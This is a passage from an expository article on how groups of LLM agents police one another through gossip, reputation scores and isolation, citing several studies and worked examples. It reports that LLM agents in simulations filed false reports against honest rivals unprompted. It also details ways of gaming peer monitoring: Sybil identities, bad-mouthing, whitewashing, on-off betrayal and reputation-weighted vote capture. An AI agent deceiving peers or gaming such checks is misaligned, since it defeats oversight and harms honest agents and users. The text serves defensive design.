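# Gossip and reputation as containment in multi-agent LLM systems, and how reputation is gamed

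## What gossip, reputation and isolation do in a group of LLM agents

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model (LLM), that exchange messages while they work on tasks or trade with one another. Any such group may contain an anomalous agent, which behaves in ways its peers don't expect. The cause can be an error, a compromise (hostile instructions planted in text the agent reads) or the intent of whoever deployed it. The other agents read its messages and act on them, so the damage spreads. One family of remedies has the agents police each other. They pass reports about the anomalous agent from peer to peer (gossip), keep a running estimate of how it behaves (reputation), and stop dealing with it if the estimate gets bad enough (isolation).

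### Teams and markets

The options for dealing with a faulty agent depend on who owns it. In an operator-run team, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, reconfigure or switch off any of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a company assistant that handles travel. A contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The error was unintentional, and the company can read the logs and fix the handoff.

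An open market has no single owner with authority over every agent, because the agents belong to different people and firms. Suppose a shopper's agent looking for running shoes finds a seller's agent it has never dealt with. It cannot inspect that agent's instructions, so it looks up how earlier buyers fared. The payment side already works. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them. Reputation systems for agents are newer, but public registries exist, including some that follow the ERC-8004 standard on the Ethereum blockchain.

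Many real arrangements fall between a team and a market, such as a trading platform whose members agree to common rules. A team can also become a market without anyone planning it. Once customers send their own agents to a firm's service desk, the firm's agent is dealing with strangers. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found few firms that deliberately connect agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception. This scarcity helps explain why so much of the research uses simulations.

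Researchers often study containment in multi-agent debate. Several agents answer the same question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, perhaps over several rounds, and a final step combines the answers into one, for instance by majority vote. Designers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, but a confident agent with a wrong answer can also persuade the others when they read it, and its own answer counts toward the final one.

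### The containment loop

Containment by peers runs as a loop: observe, report, update the score, down-weight, isolate and, in some systems, readmit.

Gossip starts when one agent observes another. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) models this with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward and are not LLMs. Each agent sees only what happens within its field of view, and records +1 when it sees a peer behave well, −1 when it sees it behave badly and 0 when it sees neither. Observations are less clear-cut with LLM agents, because somebody has to judge whether a sales claim is deceptive or an argument unsound, and an honest observer can get that wrong.

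An agent's own observation is a first-hand report. When the agent shares it with a peer or a platform that collects complaints, the recipient has a second-hand report and needs a rule for how much to believe it.

The next step turns reports into a reputation score, a number or description that summarises past behaviour and serves to predict future behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, use a formula simple enough to work by hand. In their simulations LLM agents compete for users or fish and can report rivals for breaking the rules. The score measures how reliable an agent is as a reporter:

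score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that a checking program upheld, and f is the number it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Two rejected reports lower that to 2/5, and one upheld report then raises it to 1/2. This easy recovery is a weakness, because an agent can offset its false reports with occasional true ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried a harsher version in which each rejected report carries a larger penalty than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, two rejections take a newcomer from 2/3 to 1/6.

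Down-weighting gives a low-scoring agent less influence. In the same simulations, each report adds its author's score to a tally of suspicion against the accused, and the checking program investigates only when the tally reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is enough by itself to start an investigation, while a report from an agent at 2/5 needs a further report to support it. Votes in a debate can be weighted in the same way, and *MiniRep* (2026) proposes combining debate answers by reputation. For example, two agents with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 might answer "yes", while three with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 answer "no". A plain majority vote gives "no", but if each vote counts for as much as the voter's score, "yes" wins by 1.7 to 0.8. Whether the weighted result is better depends on how the agents got their scores.

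An isolated agent receives no more tasks, or nobody reads its messages. Ye and Steinhardt remove an agent for the rest of the simulation once the checking program upholds a report against it. Other designs let each agent decide whether to isolate a peer. In RepuNet, an earlier system that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) discusses, agents update scores through encounters and gossip, then use those scores to decide whether to keep a connection.

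Readmission is the step that designers most easily neglect. An isolated agent produces no new evidence that could change its score. In Wu's model, for example, an agent that nobody observes keeps its old reputation. If an operator repairs the agent while it is isolated, the system needs an extra rule to let it back in. One option is a forgetting factor, which gives old evidence less weight over time, but this helps an attacker who waits as much as it helps a repaired agent.

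### Who keeps the scores

The loop behaves quite differently depending on where the scores are kept. Wu represents three arrangements in one model by varying only the distance over which agents share their opinions.

When the sharing distance is unlimited, every agent shares with every other, which approximates the central rating list of an online marketplace. The whole population is then warned by one agent's bad experience or misled by one successful lie. When the distance is zero, each agent relies on its own observations. Agents hear neither second-hand lies nor warnings, so a dishonest seller facing a thousand buyers could in principle cheat every one of them once.

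When agents gossip, those within range of each other average their opinions, a rule known as DeGroot updating. If one agent has seen a peer cheat and rates it −1, while its three neighbours have seen nothing and rate it 0, all four rate it −0.25 after one exchange. This gives the neighbours a mild warning but weakens the witness's own opinion. A false accusation of −1 would have moved the group by the same amount. Other designs treat first-hand evidence and testimony differently. For example, RAPS, the method of *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), discounts testimony before merging it with an agent's own evidence.

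LLM agents can also gossip in sentences. The system in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* lets them write open-ended judgements of each other instead of giving numbers, so a report can include context, such as a supplier failure that made a delivery late. Written gossip also gives attackers a new opening. Reid and colleagues describe hostile instructions that pass from agent to agent inside ordinary messages, and a written complaint about a third party could also carry such instructions.

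### Why leave the work to peers

A central monitor would be simpler than relying on peers, and is probably the better choice in a small team. But Ye and Steinhardt argue that a trusted model watching each agent separately is hard to scale up in a decentralised system, whereas the peers are already there and reading. Human reviewers are even less likely to keep up. A central monitor can also fail. Habiba and Khan (2025) stress in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* that gossip has no single point of failure, because each agent regularly passes news to a few random peers and the news can still spread through the others if one crashes. Their paper proposes a research programme and tests nothing. Peers are also an option in an open market, where no central monitor has authority over everyone.

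However, gossip is slow. If every agent that has heard a warning tells one other agent per round, the number of informed agents at best doubles each round, so a warning needs at least ten rounds to reach a group of a thousand. Until then, the anomalous agent can keep working with agents that haven't heard the warning. Habiba and Khan suggest that agents wait for the same report from several independent peers before acting on it, which protects against a single lying agent but lengthens the delay. They also expect a lot of redundant traffic, since the same news reaches an agent by many routes, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the network with false reports. Limiting how far each message can travel reduces the flood but also slows genuine warnings.

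False accusations are the more serious problem. Ye and Steinhardt ran groups of agents, half good and half bad. In one set of runs, the bad agents were models they had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulated tasks. Under the simplest rule, a single report immediately removed the accused agent. When agents marketed products on social media or competed as chatbot services, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In a third simulation, a shared fishery, the bad agents reported mostly real offenders, and the rule worked much better. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that agents benefit from removing any competitor in the first two settings, but in a fishery they benefit from removing those that overfish.

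These runs provide little evidence about a full loop, because a high proportion of the agents (half) are bad and the rule skips scoring and down-weighting. They do show that a model can abuse a reporting channel without being trained or told to.

The obvious fix is to check reports before acting on them. Even a very small checking model improved the separation of good from bad agents in all 12 combinations of setting and adversary that Ye and Steinhardt tried. But every report, true or false, then adds to the cost, and a false reporter can try again next round. Reputation helps with both problems, since reports from discredited agents trigger fewer checks. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the version with escalating penalties cost less than checking every report.

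### Older networks and the standard attacks

Gossip, reputation and isolation were used in computer networks before they were applied to language models. In peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers exchange files without a central server, designers needed a way to tell reliable peers from bad ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) traces the work that followed, including EigenTrust, which computes one global score per peer from everyone's local ratings. Ad-hoc radio networks had a similar problem, because their devices relay each other's traffic and a device can save its battery by refusing to relay. *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2002) proposed that devices detect and isolate such neighbours, which is most of the containment loop. Buchegger and Le Boudec later separated the rating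 for how a device handles traffic from the rating for how it takes part in the reporting, and used Bayesian statistics to protect against slander.

People found more ways to cheat such systems as they became more common. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, classifies attacks by the part of the system they target. The table classifies attacks on the containment loop in the same way.

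| Attack | What the attacker does | Step of the loop it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | Runs many identities that look independent | Report: one actor counts as many witnesses or voters |
| Ballot stuffing | Files false praise to raise a partner's score | Report: the score stays too high for down-weighting to begin |
| Bad-mouthing | Files false complaints to lower a rival's score | Report: the group down-weights or isolates an honest agent |
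| Whitewashing | Drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one | Isolate and readmit: the ban applies to a name nobody uses any more |
| On-off attack | Behaves well until its reputation is high, then misuses it | Update the score: past behaviour stops predicting future behaviour |

Attackers can combine these. Reid and colleagues sketch a case in which one agent registers identities A, B and C, uses them to report good dealings with a fourth identity, D, and then trades as D. A buyer's agent that looks up D finds three good reports. Waiting for three confirmations would not have helped, because A, B and C can supply them. If the accomplices have different owners, the same scheme is collusion, meaning that several agents coordinate their reports or answers towards a shared aim.

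An operator-run team is less vulnerable to attacks that need new identities, because the operator assigns the identities. It is more likely that hostile instructions will spread from one agent to several, which then report and vote as a bloc. In an open market, registration may cost almost nothing. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent witnesses, although owning many agents is not itself an attack.

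Easily created identities also make it hard to choose a newcomer's starting score. Under Ye and Steinhardt's formula, a new agent scores 2/3, while an agent with two rejected reports scores 2/5. Their simulations do not let agents re-register, but in a market with free registration a discredited agent would do better to return under another name. Prost describes an older system, Sporas, that removes this advantage by starting newcomers at the minimum score, but it also means that honest newcomers start out distrusted.

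The on-off attack works against either choice, because the attacker keeps one identity and earns its score by actually behaving well. Reid and colleagues describe a version in negotiations called "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over repeated dealings and defects when the stakes are highest.

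## What theory says about combining reports when some agents lie

Every version of the containment loop needs a rule for combining reports into one score or decision. Long before LLM agents existed, computer scientists and statisticians worked out how many liars the common rules can withstand. Each result holds only under stated conditions, and LLM agents do not meet all of those conditions.

### Averaging by gossip

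A group without a central record keeper can still compute its average opinion of a member. *Gossip-based aggregation of trust in decentralized reputation systems* (Bachrach, Parnes and colleagues, 2008) uses an algorithm called push-sum for this. Each agent holds a sum, which starts as its own rating of the member (between 0 and 1), and a weight, which starts at 1. In every round, it keeps half of each and sends the other half to a randomly chosen peer, then adds any sums and weights it receives to its own. Its estimate of the group average is its sum divided by its weight.

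Suppose agents A, B, C and D rate a seller 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so the true average is 0.5. One round might go like this:

| Agent | Own rating | Sends half to | Sum after the round | Weight after the round | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | C | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.2 | B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.4 | A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

B keeps 0.3 and receives 0.4 from A and 0.1 from C, for a sum of 0.8. It now holds three half-weights, so its estimate is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. The round narrows the range of estimates from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6. The four sums still add up to 2 and the four weights to 4. Further rounds don't change these totals, so every estimate approaches 2/4, or 0.5. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with group size.

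All this depends on every message arriving. If A's message to B is lost, 0.4 of the sum and 0.5 of the weight are lost too, and the group settles on 1.6/3.5, or 0.46, even though no agent lied. In the version that Bachrach and colleagues use, an agent that notices a failed delivery sends the message to itself instead. But *Dependability in Aggregation by Averaging* (2010) argues that an agent can't be certain of noticing a failed delivery when messages can be lost and have no time limit for arriving.

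Suppose C is the seller's accomplice and enters 1.0 instead of 0.2. The total rises to 2.8 and all four estimates move toward 0.7, including those of agents that never hear from C directly. A buyer that requires a reputation of 0.6 would now deal with the seller. The lie has less effect in a larger group, because one rating between 0 and 1 can move the average of n ratings by at most 1/n. C could try to get around this limit by entering 4, which would push all the estimates toward 1.45. But ratings between 0 and 1 cannot average more than 1, so the others would know that somebody had cheated.

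Bachrach and colleagues also analyse a lie that is much harder to detect. In every round the attacker resets its sum to equal its weight, so its own estimate is always 1. No estimate in the group ever exceeds 1, and the weights still add up correctly. If the attacker continues for long enough, all the estimates converge to 1, whatever the honest ratings were. The group can defend itself by stopping early, because after T rounds the expected shift in the average of n agents is at most T/(2n). For a group of 1,000 that stops after 20 rounds, that limit is 0.01.

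That is reassuring for a single attacker, but for 100 attackers in the same group, the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which is the whole scale and so offers no protection. Agents also have to run more rounds when a reputation is close to the threshold they require, because they need a more precise estimate to tell which side it is on. The attacker therefore has the most time when a small shift can change the decision.

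### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Push-sum computes a mean, so a single false report can move the result any distance if it is extreme enough. Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to false reports by its breakdown point, the share of false reports at which liars can move the result without limit. For the mean, this share is effectively zero. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If it discards 20% at each end, it tolerates up to 20% false reports. The median, the middle report when all are sorted by value, tolerates any share below one half.

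Suppose nine agents report on a bad seller. The honest ones all report 0.2 and the liars all report 1.0. The trimmed mean here drops the two highest and two lowest reports.

| Liars among nine | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

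The median does not move until there are five liars, when it jumps to the value they report. In practice, honest agents disagree. If five honest agents report 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their median is 0.3, and four liars reporting 1.0 raise it to 0.5. So a minority of liars can move the median to the edge of the range of honest reports, but not beyond it.

The median also discards true reports from a minority as readily as false ones, which is an important weakness for containment. Although it is the rule that best resists slander, it does nothing about an agent that cheats only a few others. For example, if a seller cheats two of nine buyers and treats the other seven well, the median report is still favorable.

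When evaluators score an answer on several criteria at once, their reports have no single middle value, so Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With n evaluators, it tolerates up to (n−1)/2 hostile ones, while two alternatives, Krum and Bulyan, tolerate (n−2)/2 and (n−3)/4. In a test on one question, eight honest LLM evaluators scored ten answers, and Jo added hostile evaluators that gave full marks to an accomplice's answer and zero to the rest. The system picked a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators but picked the accomplice's with seven, even though the honest evaluators still had a majority. The geometric median guarantees only that a minority can't shift the result arbitrarily far, and a limited shift can still change the winner. Jo expects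 this risk to grow when honest evaluators disagree strongly.

### Believing a report after k confirmations

Averages suit ratings, but for a specific claim, such as "this agent leaked a password", a group can use the confirmation rule that Habiba and Khan suggest, in which k peers must repeat the claim. *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, by Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, studies an older, stricter form of this rule in networks of computers that hold copies of the same data, of which fewer than t may be faulty. A computer accepts an update only if it was among the first to receive the update or if t different computers have sent it. At least one of those t must be correct, so the faulty computers cannot on their own get a false update accepted.

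The journal version, *Diffusion without false rumors* (2003), stresses that a correct computer also waits for t copies before passing an update on. LLM agents that gossip freely would break this condition. Suppose k is 2 and one liar tells A and B that D is a cheat. If A and B repeat the rumour, even as hearsay, C receives it from two honest agents and believes it.

Malkhi and colleagues also calculate how long the waiting takes. If each computer contacts F others per round, the delay is at least proportional to (t/F) × log(n/a), where a is the number of correct computers that had the update at the start. Requiring five confirmations instead of one makes this minimum five times as long. With random contacts the delay can be much longer, because hardly any more computers accept the update until some that lacked it at the start have collected t copies. It spreads quickly after that. For a few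 initial witnesses in a large network, their upper bound on the delay grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, while plain gossip of a single warning needs only a logarithmic number of rounds.

Another condition is that at least t correct computers must have the update from the beginning. A data source can meet this condition by sending the update to enough computers, but a victim of fraud cannot add witnesses to the fraud. If a seller has cheated only one buyer, a group that requires two confirmations never accepts the true warning. To be safe, the number of confirmations required, k, must be larger than the number of liars and no larger than the number of honest witnesses, which may be impossible for a rare offence.

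### The one-third bound

Confirmation protects each agent from false claims, but agents may still disagree about whether to isolate a member. A group may need to make that decision together, since an agent that half the group still trusts can keep passing messages through that half. Agreement is difficult because a Byzantine agent, one that may behave in any way, can tell different peers different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that without signed messages, honest participants can be sure of reaching agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. This means n agents can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if n is at least 3f+1, so ten agents can tolerate three, and nine can tolerate two.

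Suppose there are three agents, one of whom may lie, and A tells B to isolate a supplier but tells C to keep it. C then tells B that A said "keep". B can't tell whether A gave different instructions or C is misreporting A. With a fourth agent, D, three agents receive A's instruction and relay it to one another, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If A gave different instructions, B, C and D all see the same set of versions and reach the same decision. If C misreports A, B and D each have two true versions and one false one.

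University notes on the result, also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, list its assumptions: messages arrive unaltered, the receiver knows who sent each one, and agents can detect when an expected message is missing. If agents can also sign messages and nobody can forge a signature, A's two contradictory statements prove that A lied. Honest agents can then reach agreement no matter how many agents are Byzantine.

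But agreement doesn't guarantee truth. If A tells everyone the same lie and signs it, the honest agents will agree on the lie. To decide by vote whether an accusation is true, the honest agents still need to outnumber the liars, so n must be at least 2f+1.

This simple majority suffices when no agent can show different votes to different peers. In an operator-run team, a trusted program usually collects each vote once and counts it. Without such a program, signatures and a network that delivers messages within a known time can serve the same purpose, and Jo assumes both. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also arrives at 2f+1, but by treating model errors as crash faults, in which a machine simply stops. This is optimistic even for honest mistakes, because a crashed machine goes silent, while a mistaken LLM gives an answer that looks like any other. The assumption fails once an attacker controls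 an agent and can use it to lie selectively.

In a gossip network, the position of the Byzantine agents also matters. Three in a group of 100 are well below any of these limits, but if they are three of an agent's four neighbours, they control most of the reports it receives. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore uses the F-local fault model, which limits the number of Byzantine neighbours each agent can have.

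### From a majority of agents to a majority of weight

All these bounds are on the number of corrupt agents. When votes are weighted, the bound is instead on the corrupt agents' share of the total weight. *Swiper* (2023) describes this change for blockchains, where participants often have votes in proportion to the resources they have invested.

Reputation can make this condition easier or harder to meet. Suppose five of ten agents are attackers, which is far too many for either bound if all votes are equal. If the group has discredited them, so that each has a weight of 0.2 against 1 for an honest agent, they hold only a sixth of the total weight. Suppose instead that only three of the ten are attackers, but each has built up twice an honest agent's weight. They would be within the one-third bound if votes were equal, but with these weights they hold 6/13 of the total, or 46%.

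Reputation weights also change over time, and two changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose five servers each have a weight of 1, and no two may ever hold more than half the total weight. Raising one server to 1.6 is safe, because the two heaviest then hold 2.6 out of 5.6. But if someone else raises another server to 1.6 at the same time, those two hold 3.2 out of 6.2, which is more than half. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) proves that no protocol can both prevent such clashes and complete the changes if servers may fail and messages may take arbitrarily long. A group of gossiping agents that update each other's weights therefore needs either some bound on delays or a central record keeper.

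### How much weight a good record deserves

For a vote between two answers, decision theory provides an exact formula. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, take it from earlier work by Nitzan and Paroush. A voter that is right with probability p gets the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each vote's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. An agent that is right with probability p = 0.7 is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to vote "yes" when "yes" is correct as when it is wrong. If the agents vote independently, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since its vote is evidence for the opposite answer. No other rule gives a better chance of a correct decision, provided that the votes are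 independent, the values of p are known and both answers are equally likely at the outset.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the formula to LLM answers and points out that plain majority voting is optimal when all agents are equally accurate. Reputation weights therefore add little in a team made of copies of one model, and an attacker can try to manipulate them.

The formula is steep near the top of the scale. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 0.54 to an agent's weight, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. For example, nine agents might vote on whether to isolate one of their suppliers. Seven honest agents, each rated 0.70, vote to isolate it, and two attackers vote to keep it.

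| Attackers' rating | Weight of seven honest agents | Weight of two attackers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.93 | 5.89 | The honest agents win narrowly |
| 0.96 | 5.93 | 6.36 | The attackers win with two votes of nine |

These attackers do best under the rule that is optimal for honest voters. They are two of the nine voters, or 22%, which is within the one-third bound, and they would have lost an equal vote. The honest agents would also have won, by 4.9 to 1.92, under the cruder rule from the earlier MiniRep example, which weights each vote by the voter's rating.

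The formula treats p as a fixed property of the voter, so it offers no protection against an on-off attack, in which agents would earn the two ratings of 0.96 honestly before lying. An agent can also earn a high rating fairly quickly. Under Ye and Steinhardt's formula for scoring reporters, an agent with 22 upheld reports and no rejected ones would score 24/25, or 0.96.

Short records make these weights unreliable even when voters are honest. An agent that has been right in 24 of 25 cases gets a weight of 3.18, but with 23 right it would get 2.44. An agent with a perfect record gets an infinite weight, even if the record is a single vote. Berend and Kontorovich give a condition under which the estimated weights are close to the true ones. For the nine agents here, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that all the weights are within 0.5 of their true values would take roughly 15,000 observed votes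 for each agent with a true p of 0.96. The condition is sufficient but cautious, so fewer votes may be enough in practice, but few groups of agents will have records even a tenth as long.

For agents with short records, they analyse a milder weight, p − 1/2. It gives the honest agents a total of 1.4 and the attackers 0.92, and two attackers could never exceed 1.0 however good their records. The drawback is that the group benefits less from an outstanding member. That seems acceptable when agents may be hostile. Alternatively, the designer can cap the weight of any one agent.

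In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), other members of the group estimate p by judging each voter's competence and assigning log-odds scores, much as a reputation system would. The model assumes that the judges are independent of each other, an assumption that collusion violates. Log-odds rise steeply near 1, so a little false praise can add a lot of weight to an agent that already has a good record. Raising its rating from 0.90 to 0.96 increases its weight by 45%. EigenTrust and similar methods weight the judges by their own reputations, but those reputations must be estimated too.

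### Correlated votes

Independence matters just as much when all votes count equally. If nine agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If n votes have an average pairwise correlation of r, the effective number of voters is

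n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how correlation between voters limits the value of adding more of them. If each vote is correct with probability p, the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1−p)/n. A correlation of r between voters multiplies that variance by 1 + (n−1)r, so n correlated votes are as noisy as n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, ten agents count as about 1.8 independent voters, a hundred count as 1.98, and no number counts as more than 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine judges from seven model families had only two effective votes.

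The number is a summary, not a count of votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it gives the exact variance ratio only if all voters have equally variable errors. An average correlation can also hide a few questions on which all the voters fail together, and an attacker would look for those questions. If seven honest agents share a blind spot, an attacker that can stage evidence to exploit it can turn all seven against an innocent agent without needing any votes of its own.

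Correlated votes also undermine log-odds weights, because adding the weights treats each vote as independent evidence. A designer could discount agents that usually vote together. In the example with ratings of 0.96, counting the two attackers as one voter would cut their combined weight to 3.18, and the honest agents would win. But honest agents that run on the same model also vote together, so they look like colluders too. The attackers can hide their coordination by voting differently from each other on everything that doesn't matter to them.

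### Where LLM agents strain the assumptions

The classical protocols assume that a correct participant follows a fixed procedure, so that two correct machines given the same input produce the same output. LLM output is partly random, so two honest agents can read the same complaint and reach different verdicts. Their disagreement doesn't show that either is faulty, as it would in a database. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of LLM agents on settling on a common number when none of them had a stake in which one. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse, though a classical protocol tolerates one in any group of four or more. The agents were following prompts rather than executing such a protocol, so the result doesn't contradict the bound. But a designer can't count on the guarantee just because the group is large enough.

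LLM agents also lack an exact test of correctness for much of what they do. In Jo's example, where one of nine evaluators was hostile, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83 and a correct one received 56. Groups do better when agents can check an answer themselves. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that LLM groups exceeded the one-third bound on school mathematics. It is harder to check whether a sales pitch was deceptive. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* counts honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine along with hostile ones, because their peers cannot tell the two apart.

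Counting honest mistakes as faults quickly uses up the fault allowance. Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. An average of three are wrong per question, which is the most that ten agents can tolerate under the one-third bound. On about 35% of questions, four or more are wrong, so the group exceeds the bound even with no attackers.

The number of faulty agents therefore varies by question, while the theorems assume a fixed limit f. The number can also grow during a single task as more agents are compromised. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent in a company's pipeline can spread malicious intent through the trust between peers until the whole network is compromised. For example, a group that starts with one faulty member out of ten may have four before any agent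 files a report.

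## What theory says about reputation when identities are cheap

The bounds in the previous section limit the share of a group that may lie. To apply them, a group has to know how many members it has, but it can see only names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that without a trusted authority, a computer on an open network can practically never be sure that two names belong to two different machines.

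### One actor, many names

Douceur's model assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message arrives within a known time, nobody can flood the network, and cryptography stops anyone from using another member's name. Even so, the defender can directly confirm that two new names belong to separate machines only by setting a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

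A test like this measures resources, and some members have far more than others. If a market admits any agent that can solve a puzzle within a minute, and the weakest honest computer can only just do so, an attacker with 50 times that computing power can enter 50 identities. A harder puzzle would shut out the weakest honest members first.

The market also has to test everyone at once. If it admits newcomers one at a time, even the weakest computer can solve one puzzle after another and gain a new identity each time, up to 1,440 a day. A storage test avoids this problem because the market can keep requesting extracts from a large file that each identity must store. But honest members would then have to devote most of their storage to the test.

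Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker that gets five identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single weak computer can also get many names accepted. With 100 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each of 20 groups of five in turn, so that all 20 names collect enough vouchers. A system that could tolerate one-third of its names being faulty could then tolerate only one-sixtieth of the actors behind them being faulty.

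Resource tests therefore work only if members have nearly equal resources, they all test every name at the same time, and each newcomer has more vouchers than there are faulty members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look even less realistic for LLM agents, whose owners range from a shopper with a phone to a company with a data centre.

Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. He warned that an unrelated change could undermine such a system, as a privacy extension then planned for internet addresses would have done. An agent market that treats each domain name or cloud account as a separate agent similarly depends on the companies that issue them.

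### What free names cost honest newcomers

A whitewasher uses many names one after another, unlike a Sybil attacker, who uses them at once. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told invented stories in an online support group for eating disorders. After the group expelled her, she joined several others. After a similar fraud, a group for parents of premature babies made members prove that they were such parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

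To calculate how much this suspicion lowers payoffs, Friedman and Resnick use a repeated game. In each round, members of a large population meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A member that cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the population leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full and accurate history of every name.

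If names are permanent, the population can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when names are free, because a cheat can collect its payoff of 2, register under a new name, and have others cooperate with it as a newcomer. The population could threaten to stop all cooperation after any offence, but then a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

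A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. With α = 0.1, this deters name changes if established members do it in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. An honest newcomer then earns slightly less than nothing in its first round, instead of 1. The average over the whole population is

1 − α / (2 − α)

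or about 0.95, against 1 with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where members occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows with turnover and reaches 14% at α = 0.25, which matters if owners create agents for a few tasks and then delete them.

Dues take milder forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once. A new LLM agent might have to accept lower prices, payment only after delivery, or small trial tasks. In this model, trial tasks are less efficient than dues that go to established members, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

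Free names also limit how well isolation works as a punishment. A group can't put an agent in a worse position than a newcomer's, because the agent can always become a newcomer. If a seller can steal $500 on one large order and needs only $40 in discounts to build a usable record under a new name, it profits from every cycle. Faster gossip helps only if the warning arrives before the large order. Harsher penalties don't help, because they increase the incentive to abandon a damaged name, as Prost points out. He also notes that an attacker can use multiple names to get around limits on how much each identity may do. If every agent may file ten reports a day, an attacker with 50 names may file 500.

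Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history is accurate. Gossip can include false reports, so in a group that relies on it, easily replaced names probably do more harm than their formula predicts.

### EigenTrust

Agents can also use new identities to give false praise. One defence is to weight each rating by the rater's own reputation, so that praise from an unknown identity counts for little. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) developed this idea for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers were uploading fake files.

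Each peer i first counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives s(i,j). It then converts these totals into shares of trust:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / sum over all k of max(s(i,k), 0)

If A has a total of 3 for B, 1 for C and −2 for D, it places 0.75 of its trust in B, 0.25 in C and none in D. Every peer has exactly one unit of trust to give, so colluders gain nothing by awarding each other a million points. But A would also place no trust in D if the two had never met, so a complaint, true or false, can't push a score below what other peers' trust supports.

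The algorithm then computes the scores, t, by repeating one step:

new t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + ap

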